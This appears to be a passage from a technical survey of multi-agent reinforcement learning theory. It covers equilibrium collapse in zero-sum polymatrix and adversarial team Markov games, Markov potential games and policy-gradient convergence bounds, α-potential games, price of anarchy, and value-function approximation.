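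The proof needs both assumptions. Without the zero-sum condition, finding a Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard. According to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024), this holds even if the players form three teams, with common interests within each team and zero-sum games between teams. Even some correlated equilibria become hard to find. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in polymatrix games with many players, it is PPAD-hard at constant accuracy to find a correlated equilibrium where a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same for every recommendation.

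The zero-sum condition alone doesn't help either. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. The third player's payoff generally depends on both actions jointly, so the new game is not polymatrix.

### How transitions break the proof

In a Markov game, a correlated equilibrium may not yield a Nash equilibrium even if the rewards in every state are pairwise and sum to zero. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) gives a counterexample, described here with all payoffs multiplied by 20. Players 1 and 2 each choose twice whether to grab or wait. A player who grabs receives 1. If both grab the first time, each loses 10 at the second step instead of choosing again. A third player has no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two rewards. The third player's reward is one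 term for player 1's action plus one for player 2's, so the rewards are pairwise.

Suppose a shared coin, tossed at each step, determines which one of the two players should grab. Following the coin is worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ to each player. A player who ignores the coin faces an opponent who grabs half the time, so grabbing at the first step gains 1 but loses 5 in expectation. The best deviation, waiting and then grabbing, also yields 1, so the policy is a CCE.

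With private coins, both players grab at the first step a quarter of the time, and each expects

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac14\cdot10+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12=-1.625.$$

Waiting and then grabbing would still pay 1, so the marginals are not a Nash equilibrium.

The argument fails at the step claiming that correlation among the other players makes no difference, because this is false for player 3. That player gets $-2$ when the other two share a coin and $3.25$ when they toss private coins, although the other two have the same marginals in both cases. The collision depends on both of their actions, so its probability depends on their joint distribution and not just on the marginals.

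Kalogiannis and Panageas restore this step by assuming switching control, meaning that in each state a single player's action determines the distribution of the next state. The controlling player can differ between states, so the assumption covers both single-controller and turn-based games. A deviating player then faces the same Markov decision process whether or not the others correlate their actions, because its rewards depend on its neighbours' marginals and its transitions depend on either its own action or the controller's marginal. The players' values still sum to zero from every state, so the rest of the one-shot proof applies unchanged and again gives an $n\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

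The published proof instead uses an optimisation problem whose objective is the players' total gain from deviating. Cai and co-authors used linear-programming duality for one-shot games, but in Markov games the state transitions make the problem nonlinear and nonconvex, so Kalogiannis and Panageas check directly that the marginals nearly attain the problem's minimum.

The CCE has to be Markov, because a policy with memory can link player 1's action now to player 2's action later, and marginals taken state by state lose that link. V-learning's output is therefore unsuitable, but SPoCMAR's time-dependent Markov CCE works. Kalogiannis and Panageas use it to find an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the numbers of players, states, steps and actions per player, and in $1/\varepsilon$. Their counterexample shows that collapse can fail when two players jointly control a transition,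 but another efficient method might still exist for such games.

### Networked games and the star

Park and colleagues started from the stage games that value iteration has to solve and asked when these remain pairwise for every possible continuation value. With more than two players, this happens exactly when the rewards are pairwise and the transitions have the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_j w_j(s)\,P_j(s'\mid s,a_j),\qquad \sum_j w_j(s)=1.$$

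The next state is distributed as if a controller were drawn at random, with player $j$ chosen with probability $w_j(s)$, and that player's action alone determined the transition. Switching control is the case where one weight in each state is 1. In the Markov version of the fashion game, a randomly chosen influencer moves the trend towards light or dark colours. Park and colleagues call this version constant-sum when links join only conformists to rebels. However, the game also rewards conformists for following the trend and rebels for opposing it. Those bonuses vary with play, so keeping the total constant would require another player whose reward offsets them.

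Equilibrium collapse still holds under the random draw because each term of the transition formula involves only one player's action. Park and colleagues bound the error of the resulting Nash equilibrium by $(n+1)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the deviation gains as above gives the tighter bound $n\varepsilon$. With three players and $\gamma=0.5$, the bounds are $8\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$, respectively.

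For known games with a finite horizon, an algorithm can work backwards, solving a one-shot zero-sum polymatrix game at each state and step. The errors add up over the steps, so an error of 0.01 at each of ten steps gives a total error of at most 0.1. With a suitable solver for the stage games, the number of iterations needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. Kalogiannis and Panageas had conjectured that this rate was possible.

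Stationary equilibria remain hard to compute. Park and colleagues prove that, with $\gamma=1/2$ and a constant error, finding a perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-hard if the network contains a triangle or a chain of four players. Any other connected network is a star, in which the only links are between one central player and each of the others. Their hardness proof for non-perfect equilibria relies on the recently proved PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

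The reduction starts from the hard two-player turn-based games of Daskalakis and colleagues and adds a third player, who has no choices and receives minus the sum of the other players' rewards. Only one player acts in each state of a turn-based game, so the third player's reward depends on one action and is pairwise, whereas in a one-shot game it would depend jointly on two actions. The reduction therefore turns any two-player turn-based game into a zero-sum polymatrix game without changing its equilibria.

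The theorem holds if the network describes only which players affect each other's rewards. Under Park and colleagues' definition, however, a player can affect transitions only if it is linked to every other player. In a chain of four players, no player is linked to all the others, so none can influence the state, and one can solve each state separately as a one-shot game.

In a star, the central player is the only controller, and each outer player's reward depends only on its own action and the centre's. Since all rewards sum to zero, the outer players' rewards add up to the negative of the centre's. The stage game then behaves like a two-player zero-sum game, and value iteration is again a contraction. In other networks, a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, even though the payoffs in each sum to zero, so value iteration has to select among them, as in general-sum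 games.

Park and colleagues also show that a learning rule called fictitious play converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in star networks. Each player tracks how often the others have taken each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. The theorem assumes that play visits every state infinitely often and that players update their value estimates more slowly than their beliefs about each other. It gives no rate of convergence.

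### Policy gradient with one controller

*Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) shows that stationary Nash equilibria are tractable when a game has both collapse and a single controller. Neither condition is enough on its own, because stationary equilibria are hard to find in turn-based games, which have collapse, and in general single-controller games. Farina and colleagues point out that the hard single-controller games can't have collapse, because optimistic policy gradient would otherwise solve them.

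In a policy gradient method, each player repeatedly shifts its action probabilities in the direction that most increases its value. In matching pennies, plain gradient steps make the players circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The optimistic version damps this circling by using the latest gradient twice, first to update a reference policy and then to take a further step from there, as if the next gradient would be the same.

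Standard convergence proofs for such methods use the Minty property. Write $x$ for all the players' action probabilities and $F(x)$ for minus their gradients. The property requires some fixed target $x^*$ with

$$\langle x-x^*,\,F(x)\rangle\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every }x,$$

so that the gradients never point away from the target. Daskalakis and co-authors showed in 2020 that this fails even in a two-player zero-sum game with one controller.

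The failure comes from how the gradient weights the states. For player $i$, the gradient at state $s$ and action $a$ is $d(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$, where $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under the current policies. But the true gain from switching to a target policy $\pi_i^*$ is

$$\sum_s d^*(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_i^*(a\mid s)-\pi_i(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_i(s,a),$$

where $d^*(s)$ is the expected number of visits after the switch. If a state gets 0.1 visits now but would get 1 after the switch, the gradient gives it only a tenth of the weight it needs.

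With a single controller, the other players can't change how often each state is visited, so for them $d=d^*$. The correction divides the controller's gradient in each state by $d(s)$. This leaves the weight $d^*(s)$, which depends only on the target and stays fixed throughout learning. If several players controlled transitions, $d^*$ would also depend on the others' changing policies, so the weight would change during learning.

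For any sequence of product policies, collapse guarantees a fixed target policy $\pi^*$ such that the players' gains from switching to it, each while the others keep their policies, sum to at least zero over the whole sequence. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that one of the first $T$ policies is a stationary $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where $T$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a polynomial in the size of the game and some measures of how well play covers the states.

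This guarantee requires that each player receives its exact gradient, that every state has a non-negligible chance of being the starting state, and that the game has a positive chance of ending at every step. The controller, unlike the other players, also needs to estimate its visits to each state. The bound guarantees that some policy in the sequence is good, but not necessarily the last one.

### A team against one opponent

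An adversarial team Markov game has several players with identical rewards and one adversary, whose reward is minus the team's total. Any player may affect the transitions. The team members choose their actions independently, so the game is not equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game in which the team acts as one player.

In adversarial team games, the marginals of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) need not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the adversary has only one action and two team members each receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If a shared fair coin selects A or B for both, each expects 1.5. A member who ignores the coin expects at most 1, so this is a CCE. If each member flips a private coin instead, each expects 0.75 but could get 1 by always choosing A, so the marginals are not a Nash equilibrium.

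Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, nevertheless find stationary $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria in time polynomial in the number of states, the sum of the action counts, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Their algorithm, IPGMax, has two phases:

1. The adversary plays a best response to the team's current policies, and each team member then takes its own gradient step. Repeating this reduces $\phi(x)=\max_y V(x,y)$, the most that the adversary can get against team policies $x$. It stops near a point where no small change of $x$ reduces $\phi$ much further.
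2. With the team's policies fixed, a linear program finds a policy for the adversary that completes the equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows why the second phase is necessary. If the team's only member tosses a fair coin, every policy of the adversary is a best response, including always showing heads. But if the adversary always shows heads, the team member gains by deviating. The two are in equilibrium only if the adversary also tosses a fair coin, and the linear program has to find that policy.

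To prove that such a policy always exists, Kalogiannis and colleagues describe the adversary's decision problem with one constraint for each state and adversary action. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how strongly the constraint limits the solution. These multipliers act as visit frequencies, and rescaling them in each state gives the adversary's action probabilities.

The stated bound on the number of iterations is polynomial but large. It grows as $S^8$, $1/\varepsilon^4$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^{12}$, and the last factor alone is $10^{12}$ when $\gamma=0.9$. The linear program also assumes that one can simulate the adversary's decision problem efficiently, since writing out the full game would take space exponential in the number of players.

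An algorithm whose running time grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is unlikely to exist, because it would efficiently solve every problem in CLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and the local-search class PLS. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) placed the one-shot version of the problem in CLS, and *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proved that it is CLS-complete even with two team members and one adversary. In the hard games, the adversary can earn a large payoff whenever the two team members use different strategies, which forces them to play nearly the same strategy.

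A second adversary makes the problem even harder. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium with inverse-polynomial error is PPAD-complete when a team of two players faces two adversaries, even in one-shot games. A polynomial-time algorithm like IPGMax therefore cannot be extended to two adversaries unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

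IPGMax works only when the rewards and transitions are known. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes this requirement with an algorithm in which players see only the states and their own actions and rewards. The adversary maximises its value minus a small penalty, $\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|\lambda\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is its occupancy measure. The penalty favours spreading visits over many state-action pairs, so the adversary has exactly one best response. In matching pennies against an opponent who flips a fair coin, that response is to flip a fair coin too, and no linear program is needed.

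The number of samples is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the parameters of the game, including how evenly the starting distribution and later play cover the states. The players don't exchange information, but the team and the adversary have to take turns updating. The paper leaves open whether they could update simultaneously at different speeds.

### Rewards and transitions that add across players

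An older class of games, studied since the 1970s, requires even less interaction between the players' actions. In an ARAT game (additive rewards, additive transitions), both the rewards and the transition probabilities are sums with one term per player:

$$r_i(s,a)=\sum_j r_{ij}(s,a_j),\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_j P_j(s'\mid s,a_j).$$

"Additive" here means additive across players within a single step. This differs from additivity over time, where a player's objective is a sum of per-step rewards. ARAT games usually have both properties.

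The fish-stock game has additive rewards, because a player gets 1 if it harvests plus 2 if the other restrains. Its transitions are not additive, because the stock stays Full only if both restrain. They would be additive if each restraining player added $1/2$ to the probability that the stock stays Full. Restraining would then add $0.5\cdot\tfrac12V=0.25V$ to a player's payoff and harvesting would add 1, regardless of what the other player did that season.

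In ARAT games, the marginals of a Markov $\varepsilon$-CCE form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, without the factor $n$, even if the game is not zero-sum. This is because every player's value under a Markov policy depends only on the marginals, both when the player obeys the signal and when it ignores it. With a finite horizon, a Nash equilibrium can be found by working backwards, without computing a CCE first. In each state, each player takes the action that maximizes the part of its value that depends on its own action, which gives a deterministic Nash equilibrium in time-dependent policies.

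Stationary equilibria of ARAT games may require randomisation. Turn-based games are ARAT games in which only the acting player's terms vary. In one of them, the keep-or-send game, both players must randomise in the only stationary equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum ARAT game, however, every stage game has an equilibrium in deterministic actions, so Shapley's argument gives optimal policies that are both stationary and deterministic.

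Much of the interest in ARAT games comes from infinite state spaces, where Fink's theorem doesn't apply and it is hard to prove that stationary equilibria exist. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, prove that a stationary equilibrium exists even if each player must keep a second discounted payoff above a given level. They assume that action sets are compact, that transitions have densities with respect to a common reference distribution, and that these densities and the payoffs are continuous in the actions. The equilibrium also holds against history-dependent deviations.

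Another goal in the classical literature is a finite-step algorithm, which reaches an exact solution after finitely many operations but need not run in polynomial time. For example, in a zero-sum ARAT game with 30 states and two actions per player, one could try every pair of deterministic stationary policies, but there are $2^{60}$ pairs, or about $10^{18}$. In general-sum ARAT games, finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is itself PPAD-hard, because these games include the hard turn-based games of Daskalakis and colleagues.

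## Games in which one function tracks every player's gain

Equilibrium collapse mainly helps in games where the players' payoffs offset each other. When their incentives align, a potential function can help instead. In a Markov potential game, this single function of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as a deviating player gains. If each player follows its own gradient, together they increase the potential and get close to a Nash equilibrium without a mediator, a shared seed or knowledge of each other's rewards.

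### Which games have a potential

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, require a function $\Phi$ such that, for every player $i$, every state $s$, every stationary product policy $\pi$ and every alternative $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)\ =\ \Phi^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)-\Phi^{\pi}(s).$$

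Equivalently, each player's value is the potential plus a "dummy" term that depends only on the other players' policies. In a common-interest game, the shared value is itself a potential.

A joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ is a Nash equilibrium, because a profitable deviation would raise $\Phi$. Leonardos and colleagues also prove that at least one equilibrium is deterministic. If the players start from a maximiser and switch one at a time to deterministic best responses, $\Phi$ stays at its maximum. The keep-or-send game therefore has no potential, because both players must randomise in its only stationary equilibrium.

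Yet each state of the keep-or-send game has a potential when taken as a one-shot game, because only one player has a choice there. A Markov game can therefore lack a potential even when every state has one. Leonardos and colleagues give a simpler example with two states and fixed rewards. Player A gets 2 in one state, player B gets 2 in the other, and the game changes state whenever their actions differ, so the players are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state.

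Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a zero-sum state. Suppose that in the next state each player receives the reward the other has just received, divided by the discount factor. Both players then get the same discounted total over the two steps.

A potential in every state is enough to give the whole game a potential if the players' actions don't affect the transitions. The visits to each state are then fixed, so the discounted sum of the states' potentials is a potential for the game. Potentials in every state are also enough, for any transitions, if each player's reward is the state's potential plus a constant that is the same in every state.

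### The fish stock has no potential

Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 restrain when the stock is Full. In a single season, player 1's expected reward is

$$1-x+2y\ =\ -(x+y)+(1+3y).$$

The first part is a potential for the one-shot game and equals, up to a constant, the expected number of players who harvest. The second part is a dummy term because player 1 can't affect it.

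Over many seasons, the stock stays Full with probability $xy$ each time, so the values are

$$V_1=\frac{1-x+2y}{1-0.5xy},\qquad V_2=\frac{1-y+2x}{1-0.5xy}.$$

The former dummy term is now $(1+3y)/(1-0.5xy)$, which player 1 can affect. If player 1 restrains more often, the stock stays Full for longer and player 1 collects $1+3y$ more times.

If the game had a potential, $V_1-\Phi$ would depend only on $y$ and $V_2-\Phi$ only on $x$. Both values would then have the same mixed partial derivative as $\Phi$. But

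$$\frac{\partial^2V_1}{\partial x\,\partial y}-\frac{\partial^2V_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}=\frac{3(y-x)}{(1-0.5xy)^3},$$

which is zero only when $x=y$. A sequence of four deviations, starting from mutual harvesting, shows the same thing without calculus:

| Deviation | Gain to the player who deviates |
|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to restraining | $0-1=-1$ |
| Player 2 switches to restraining half the time | $10/3-3=1/3$ |
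| Player 1 goes back to harvesting | $2-4/3=2/3$ |
| Player 2 goes back to harvesting | $1-1/2=1/2$ |

The players are back where they started, so the changes in a potential would have to sum to zero, but the gains sum to $1/2$.

Checking only deterministic policies would not reveal the problem. For those four policy pairs, the function that is 1 when the players' actions match and 0 otherwise tracks every player's gain exactly. It fails only when players randomise, which they must do while adjusting their policies gradually.

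The game does have an ordinal potential, a function that gets the sign of every gain right but not its size. Player 1's derivative is $(y^2+0.5y-1)/(1-0.5xy)^2$, so its sign depends only on $y$, and the function

$$(x^2+0.5x-1)(y^2+0.5y-1)$$

rises exactly when a deviating player gains. According to Leonardos and colleagues, independent gradient steps still converge to a Nash equilibrium in ordinal games with a differentiable potential, but they can't say how fast. Their own example of a cooperative game without an exact potential has the same form as the fish stock: play continues only while both players choose a particular action.

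### Why independent gradient steps reach an equilibrium

Since the dummy term doesn't depend on player $i$'s policy, the gradient of $V_i$ with respect to that policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$. When all players simultaneously take a gradient step on their own values, they together take one gradient step on $\Phi$.

The players have to take small steps. In the earlier game, two team members get 2 each for matching on A and 1 each for matching on B. If one starts at A and the other at B, and both keep jumping to their best responses, they swap actions forever. Small gradient steps take both to A. Leonardos and colleagues bound how quickly the gradient of $\Phi$ can change and use this to derive a step size of $(1-\gamma)^3/(2n\gamma A_{\max})$, where $n$ is the number of players and $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions. With this step size, every joint step that moves the policies raises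 $\Phi$. Because $\Phi$ is bounded, the players must eventually reach a nearly stationary point, where no small change raises it much.

A stationary point need not be a maximum. In the A-or-B game, the players are at a stationary point when each chooses A a third of the time, although both would gain if both chose A more often. Stationary points are still Nash equilibria, because gradient domination guarantees that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

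To see why, write $G(s)$ for the most that player $i$ can gain by changing its action once in state $s$ and then returning to its policy. As before, $d(s)$ and $d^*(s)$ are the expected discounted visits to $s$ before and after player $i$ switches policy, here to a best response. The best first-order improvement is $\sum_s d(s)G(s)$, and the true gain from the best response satisfies

$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sum_s d^*(s)\,G(s)\ \le\ \max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d(s)}\ \sum_s d(s)\,G(s).$$

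If player $i$ has no first-order improvement and play reaches every state, $G(s)$ is zero everywhere, so player $i$ is already playing a best response. This argument requires additive rewards because it splits the gain from a new policy into gains at each visit. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) treats potential games in which utilities don't split this way.

### The distribution mismatch coefficient

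The ratio $d^*(s)/d(s)$ can be very large. For example, a game might have a corridor of 20 states in which only the last gives a reward. In each of the other 19, a single player chooses between moving to the next state and ending the game. A player who chooses at random reaches the last state about twice in a million attempts, while one who always moves on reaches it every time. But raising the probability of moving on from 0.50 to 0.51 in all 19 states adds less than one success per million attempts. The gradient is therefore almost zero, even though the policy is very far from a best response.

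Convergence bounds describe this problem with the distribution mismatch coefficient,

$$D=\max_{\pi,s}\frac{(1-\gamma)\,d^{\pi}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

which compares how often a policy can visit a state with how often play starts there. If play starts uniformly at random over $S$ states, $D$ is at most $S$. If the corridor game always starts at the first state, $\mu(s)$ is zero for the others and $D$ is infinite, so a bound that contains $D$ guarantees nothing.

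With exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues prove that one of the first

$$T=\frac{16\,n\gamma D^2 S A_{\max}\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}$$

policies is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential. This is polynomial in the number of players and avoids the curse of multiagents. It is still a large number: two players with two actions each, 20 states, $\gamma=0.9$, $D=20$, $\Phi_{\max}=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ give about $5\times10^{13}$ steps. If the players must estimate their gradients from play, the bound grows as $D^4/\varepsilon^6$.

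These bounds seem very pessimistic. Leonardos and colleagues tested a game in which eight players choose among four locations. The players prefer crowded locations, but all of them are penalized after more than half gather in one place. The theoretical step size is about $10^{-8}$. With steps of $10^{-4}$, all ten runs reached the expected equilibrium, in which the players split evenly between the two best locations. Runs with steps of $10^{-3}$ did not converge reliably.

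### Faster rates and larger state spaces

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove the factor $d(s)$ from the gradient. Each player moves its policy in every state directly towards the actions with higher values, so rarely visited states learn as fast as the others. The number of steps is of order

$$\frac{\min(D,S)^4\,nA\,C_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\widetilde D^2\,n^2A^2\,C_\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^9\,\varepsilon^4},$$

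depending on the step size. Here $A$ is the number of actions per player and $C_\Phi$ is the range of the potential. The coefficient $\widetilde D$ replaces $\mu$ with whichever distribution covers the states best, so it never exceeds $S$, even if play always starts in the same place.

Both bounds are finite in the corridor, where the earlier one was infinite, but they aren't smaller in every game. With 20 states and $D=20$, the factor $\min(D,S)^4$ is 160,000, while $D^2S$ in the earlier bound is 8,000. They are smaller when there are many states but $D$ is small. For example, $D=1$ for any number of states if actions don't affect transitions and play starts from the long-run distribution.

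Ding and colleagues also extend the method to state spaces that are infinite or too large to list. They assume that, under every joint policy, player $i$'s action values, averaged over the other players' actions, are linear in known features of the state and player $i$'s own action. Each player fits the weights by regression on sampled runs and then updates its policy as before. The method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples.

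The bound for this version again depends on $D$. Removing $d(s)$ from the update helps only if a player knows its action values in states it rarely visits, and sampled runs contain little information about those states. The players explore by mixing a small share of random actions into their policies, but in the corridor even fully random play almost never reaches the end. Players with separate linear classes need other methods to seek out such states.

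Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, avoid the coefficient by having players learn one at a time. In each round of their algorithm, Nash-CA, each player learns a best response while the others keep their policies fixed, using a standard single-player algorithm that explores poorly known states. Only the player with the largest estimated improvement then changes its policy, and Nash-CA stops when no estimated improvement exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. Each change raises the potential by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, so there are at most $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ rounds.

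For small $\varepsilon$, the total in a game with $H$ steps is about

$$\frac{\Phi_{\max}\,H^3S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes, and the resulting equilibrium is deterministic. For larger errors, a second term with $S^2/\varepsilon^2$ dominates. In the earlier example of ten players with five actions each, 10 steps, 100 states and an error of 1, that term gives about $5\times10^{10}$ episodes, compared with $10^{15}$ for the method that samples every joint action. Song and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can find a deterministic equilibrium with fewer than order $H^2\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which leaves a large gap.

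*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) removed the mismatch coefficient when all players learn at once. In the most demanding version, play never restarts, and each player sees only the state and its own cost at each step. There, the average gain from deviating falls as $T^{-2/15}$ over $T$ steps, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about $10^{15}$ steps even if the constants are 1. The rate improves to $T^{-1/4}$ when players hold their policies fixed while they collect data.

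To remove the coefficient, Etesami assumes that players who keep exploring reach every state from every other within a bounded time, with at least some fixed probability. The fish stock violates this assumption because an Empty stock never recovers. The bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink with $T$ and depends on how much one player's action can change the distribution of the next state. The bound is therefore most useful in games with many players who each have little influence.

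| Source | How the players learn | Data needed for error $\varepsilon$ | Mismatch coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Simultaneous gradient steps | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | Simultaneous steps on action values | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | One player at a time, with exploration | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | No |
| Etesami | Simultaneous steps without restarts | $1/\varepsilon^{7.5}$, plus a fixed error | No |

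Etesami reports that Sun and co-authors achieve a faster rate, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ iterations, when players can evaluate their policies exactly and each player's best action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin.

### Games that almost have a potential

Few realistic games have an exact potential, and it is hard to check whether a given game does. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows a deviating player's gain and the change in $\Phi$ to differ by up to $\alpha$. Every finite Markov game satisfies this definition for some $\alpha$, so the size of $\alpha$ matters more than whether a game meets the definition.

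For the fish stock, the function

$$\Phi(x,y)=\frac{V_1+V_2}{2}-1.5\,(x+y)$$

tracks every gain to within 0.32. No function can do better than 0.125, because the four gains in the table above add up to $1/2$ and at least one of them must be off by a quarter of that.

A policy that maximises $\Phi$ is an $\alpha$-Nash equilibrium, because no deviation raises $\Phi$ and the deviating player's gain exceeds the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$. In the fish-stock game, the two maximisers, mutual restraint and mutual harvesting, are both exact equilibria.

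Gradient steps come with a much weaker guarantee than a maximiser does. Guo and colleagues prove that the players' average gain from deviating after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\min(D,S)^2\sqrt{nA}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{C_\Phi}{T}+n^2\alpha}.$$

The $\alpha$ term remains however long the players learn, because an error of up to $\alpha$ per player and step can cancel their progress on $\Phi$. With two players, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $D=1$, this term is $4000\sqrt\alpha$, ignoring constants, so guaranteeing an error of 1 requires $\alpha$ below about $6\times10^{-8}$. Etesami shows that $\alpha$ enters only as a single added term if the potential is the discounted sum of some function of states and joint actions.

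Guo and colleagues bound $\alpha$ for two kinds of game. One is a perturbed team game, in which each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most $\kappa$. They prove that $\alpha\le2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$ for this game, but using the common value as the potential gives a tighter bound directly. Each player's value differs from the common value by at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, so the error in any gain is at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. For $\kappa=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, their bound is 2 and the direct bound is 0.2.

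The other kind is a Markov congestion game, where players share resources such as roads and their total use affects the next state. The bound on $\alpha$ falls as $1/n$, because one player among many hardly affects the transitions. But the model also divides each player's payoff by $n$, so the error doesn't shrink relative to a player's possible payoff.

For other games, Guo and colleagues compute an upper bound on $\alpha$ using a linear program with infinitely many constraints, one for each possible deviation. In a three-player team game, the computed bound grew much more slowly with the discount factor than the value given by their formula.

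*Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (2024) measures how close a game is to a potential game in a way that also keeps each player's gradient close to the potential's, so the potential rises until play is near a Nash equilibrium. *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) extends $\alpha$-potentials to a broader class of dynamic games. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers players who see only part of the state.

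### A potential does not measure welfare

In the one-season fish-stock game, the potential is the number of players who harvest. The total payoff is 4 if nobody harvests, 3 if one player does and 2 if both do. The total payoff therefore falls with each increase in the potential and is lowest where the potential is highest.

When a game has several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the players reach. In the A-or-B game, players who both start with a probability of A below $1/3$ move to B and get 1 each instead of 2. If A gave them 100 each, they would still move to B from a starting probability below $1/101$. In the repeated fish-stock game, players who start by restraining half the time are below the threshold of 0.78, so gradient steps take them to permanent harvesting, where each gets 1 instead of 4.

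The price of anarchy measures this loss as the ratio between the players' total value in an equilibrium and the highest total they could achieve. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, bound it for smooth games, in which one player's policy has a limited effect on the others' values. Let $W(\pi)$ be the total value of a joint policy and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest total. The game is smooth if there are constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ such that, for every $\pi$,

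$$\sum_iV_i^{\pi_i^*\times\pi_{-i}}\ \ge\ \lambda W(\pi^*)-\beta W(\pi).$$

If $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching to its part of $\pi^*$, so $W(\pi)$ is at least the left-hand side. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{W(\pi)}{W(\pi^*)}\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

The argument doesn't use a potential, so the bound covers every smooth Markov game. In the fish-stock game, permanent harvesting yields a total of 2 out of a possible 8, so no choice of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ can guarantee more than a quarter of the best total.

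## Function approximation shared by all players

V-learning and most of the other algorithms for unknown games keep a separate estimate for each state, so they learn nothing about states they have not visited. If the fish live in ten fishing grounds, each with one of 100 stock levels, the game has $100^{10}=10^{20}$ states, and even a very long run of play visits almost none of them. The learner therefore has to infer the value of a new state from similar ones. It does this by picking a function from a hypothesis class, such as all linear functions of some known features or all neural networks with a given architecture.

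The most direct choice is a joint class, whose functions take the state and all players' actions as input. A joint class can remove the dependence on the number of states, but it often doesn't remove the curse of multiagents, so some methods give each player a separate class.

### What a value model has to satisfy

Single-agent theory usually assumes that the function class is realizable and complete. Realizability means that the class contains the true action values. Completeness means that for any $f$ in the class, the class also contains the backup of $f$, which is the current reward plus the expected value of the next state according to $f$.

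Realizability alone is not enough, because errors can still grow when the learner repeatedly fits backed-up values. In a simple example, two states both lead to the second one, with no rewards and a discount factor of 0.9. The class gives the first state the value $\theta$ and the second $2\theta$, so it contains the true values, at $\theta=0$. A backup gives both states the value $0.9\cdot2\theta=1.8\theta$, which no function in the class matches unless $\theta=0$. The least-squares fit replaces $\theta$ with $1.08\theta$, so any initial error grows by 8% per round and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 rounds. With completeness, the class always contains the function the learner is trying to fit, and more data brings the fit closer to it.

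In a Markov decision process, the learner can focus on one function, the optimal action values, and one backup, which assumes the best action in the next state. A general-sum game has no single optimal value function, because each player has its own values, and those values depend on the equilibrium.

One could still back up the values of a stage-game equilibrium, as Nash-Q does. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a version by Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023) whose regret bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. But their algorithm must find a Nash equilibrium of every stage game, which is PPAD-hard. Errors in the fitted values can also change the result completely near a jump in the equilibrium value.

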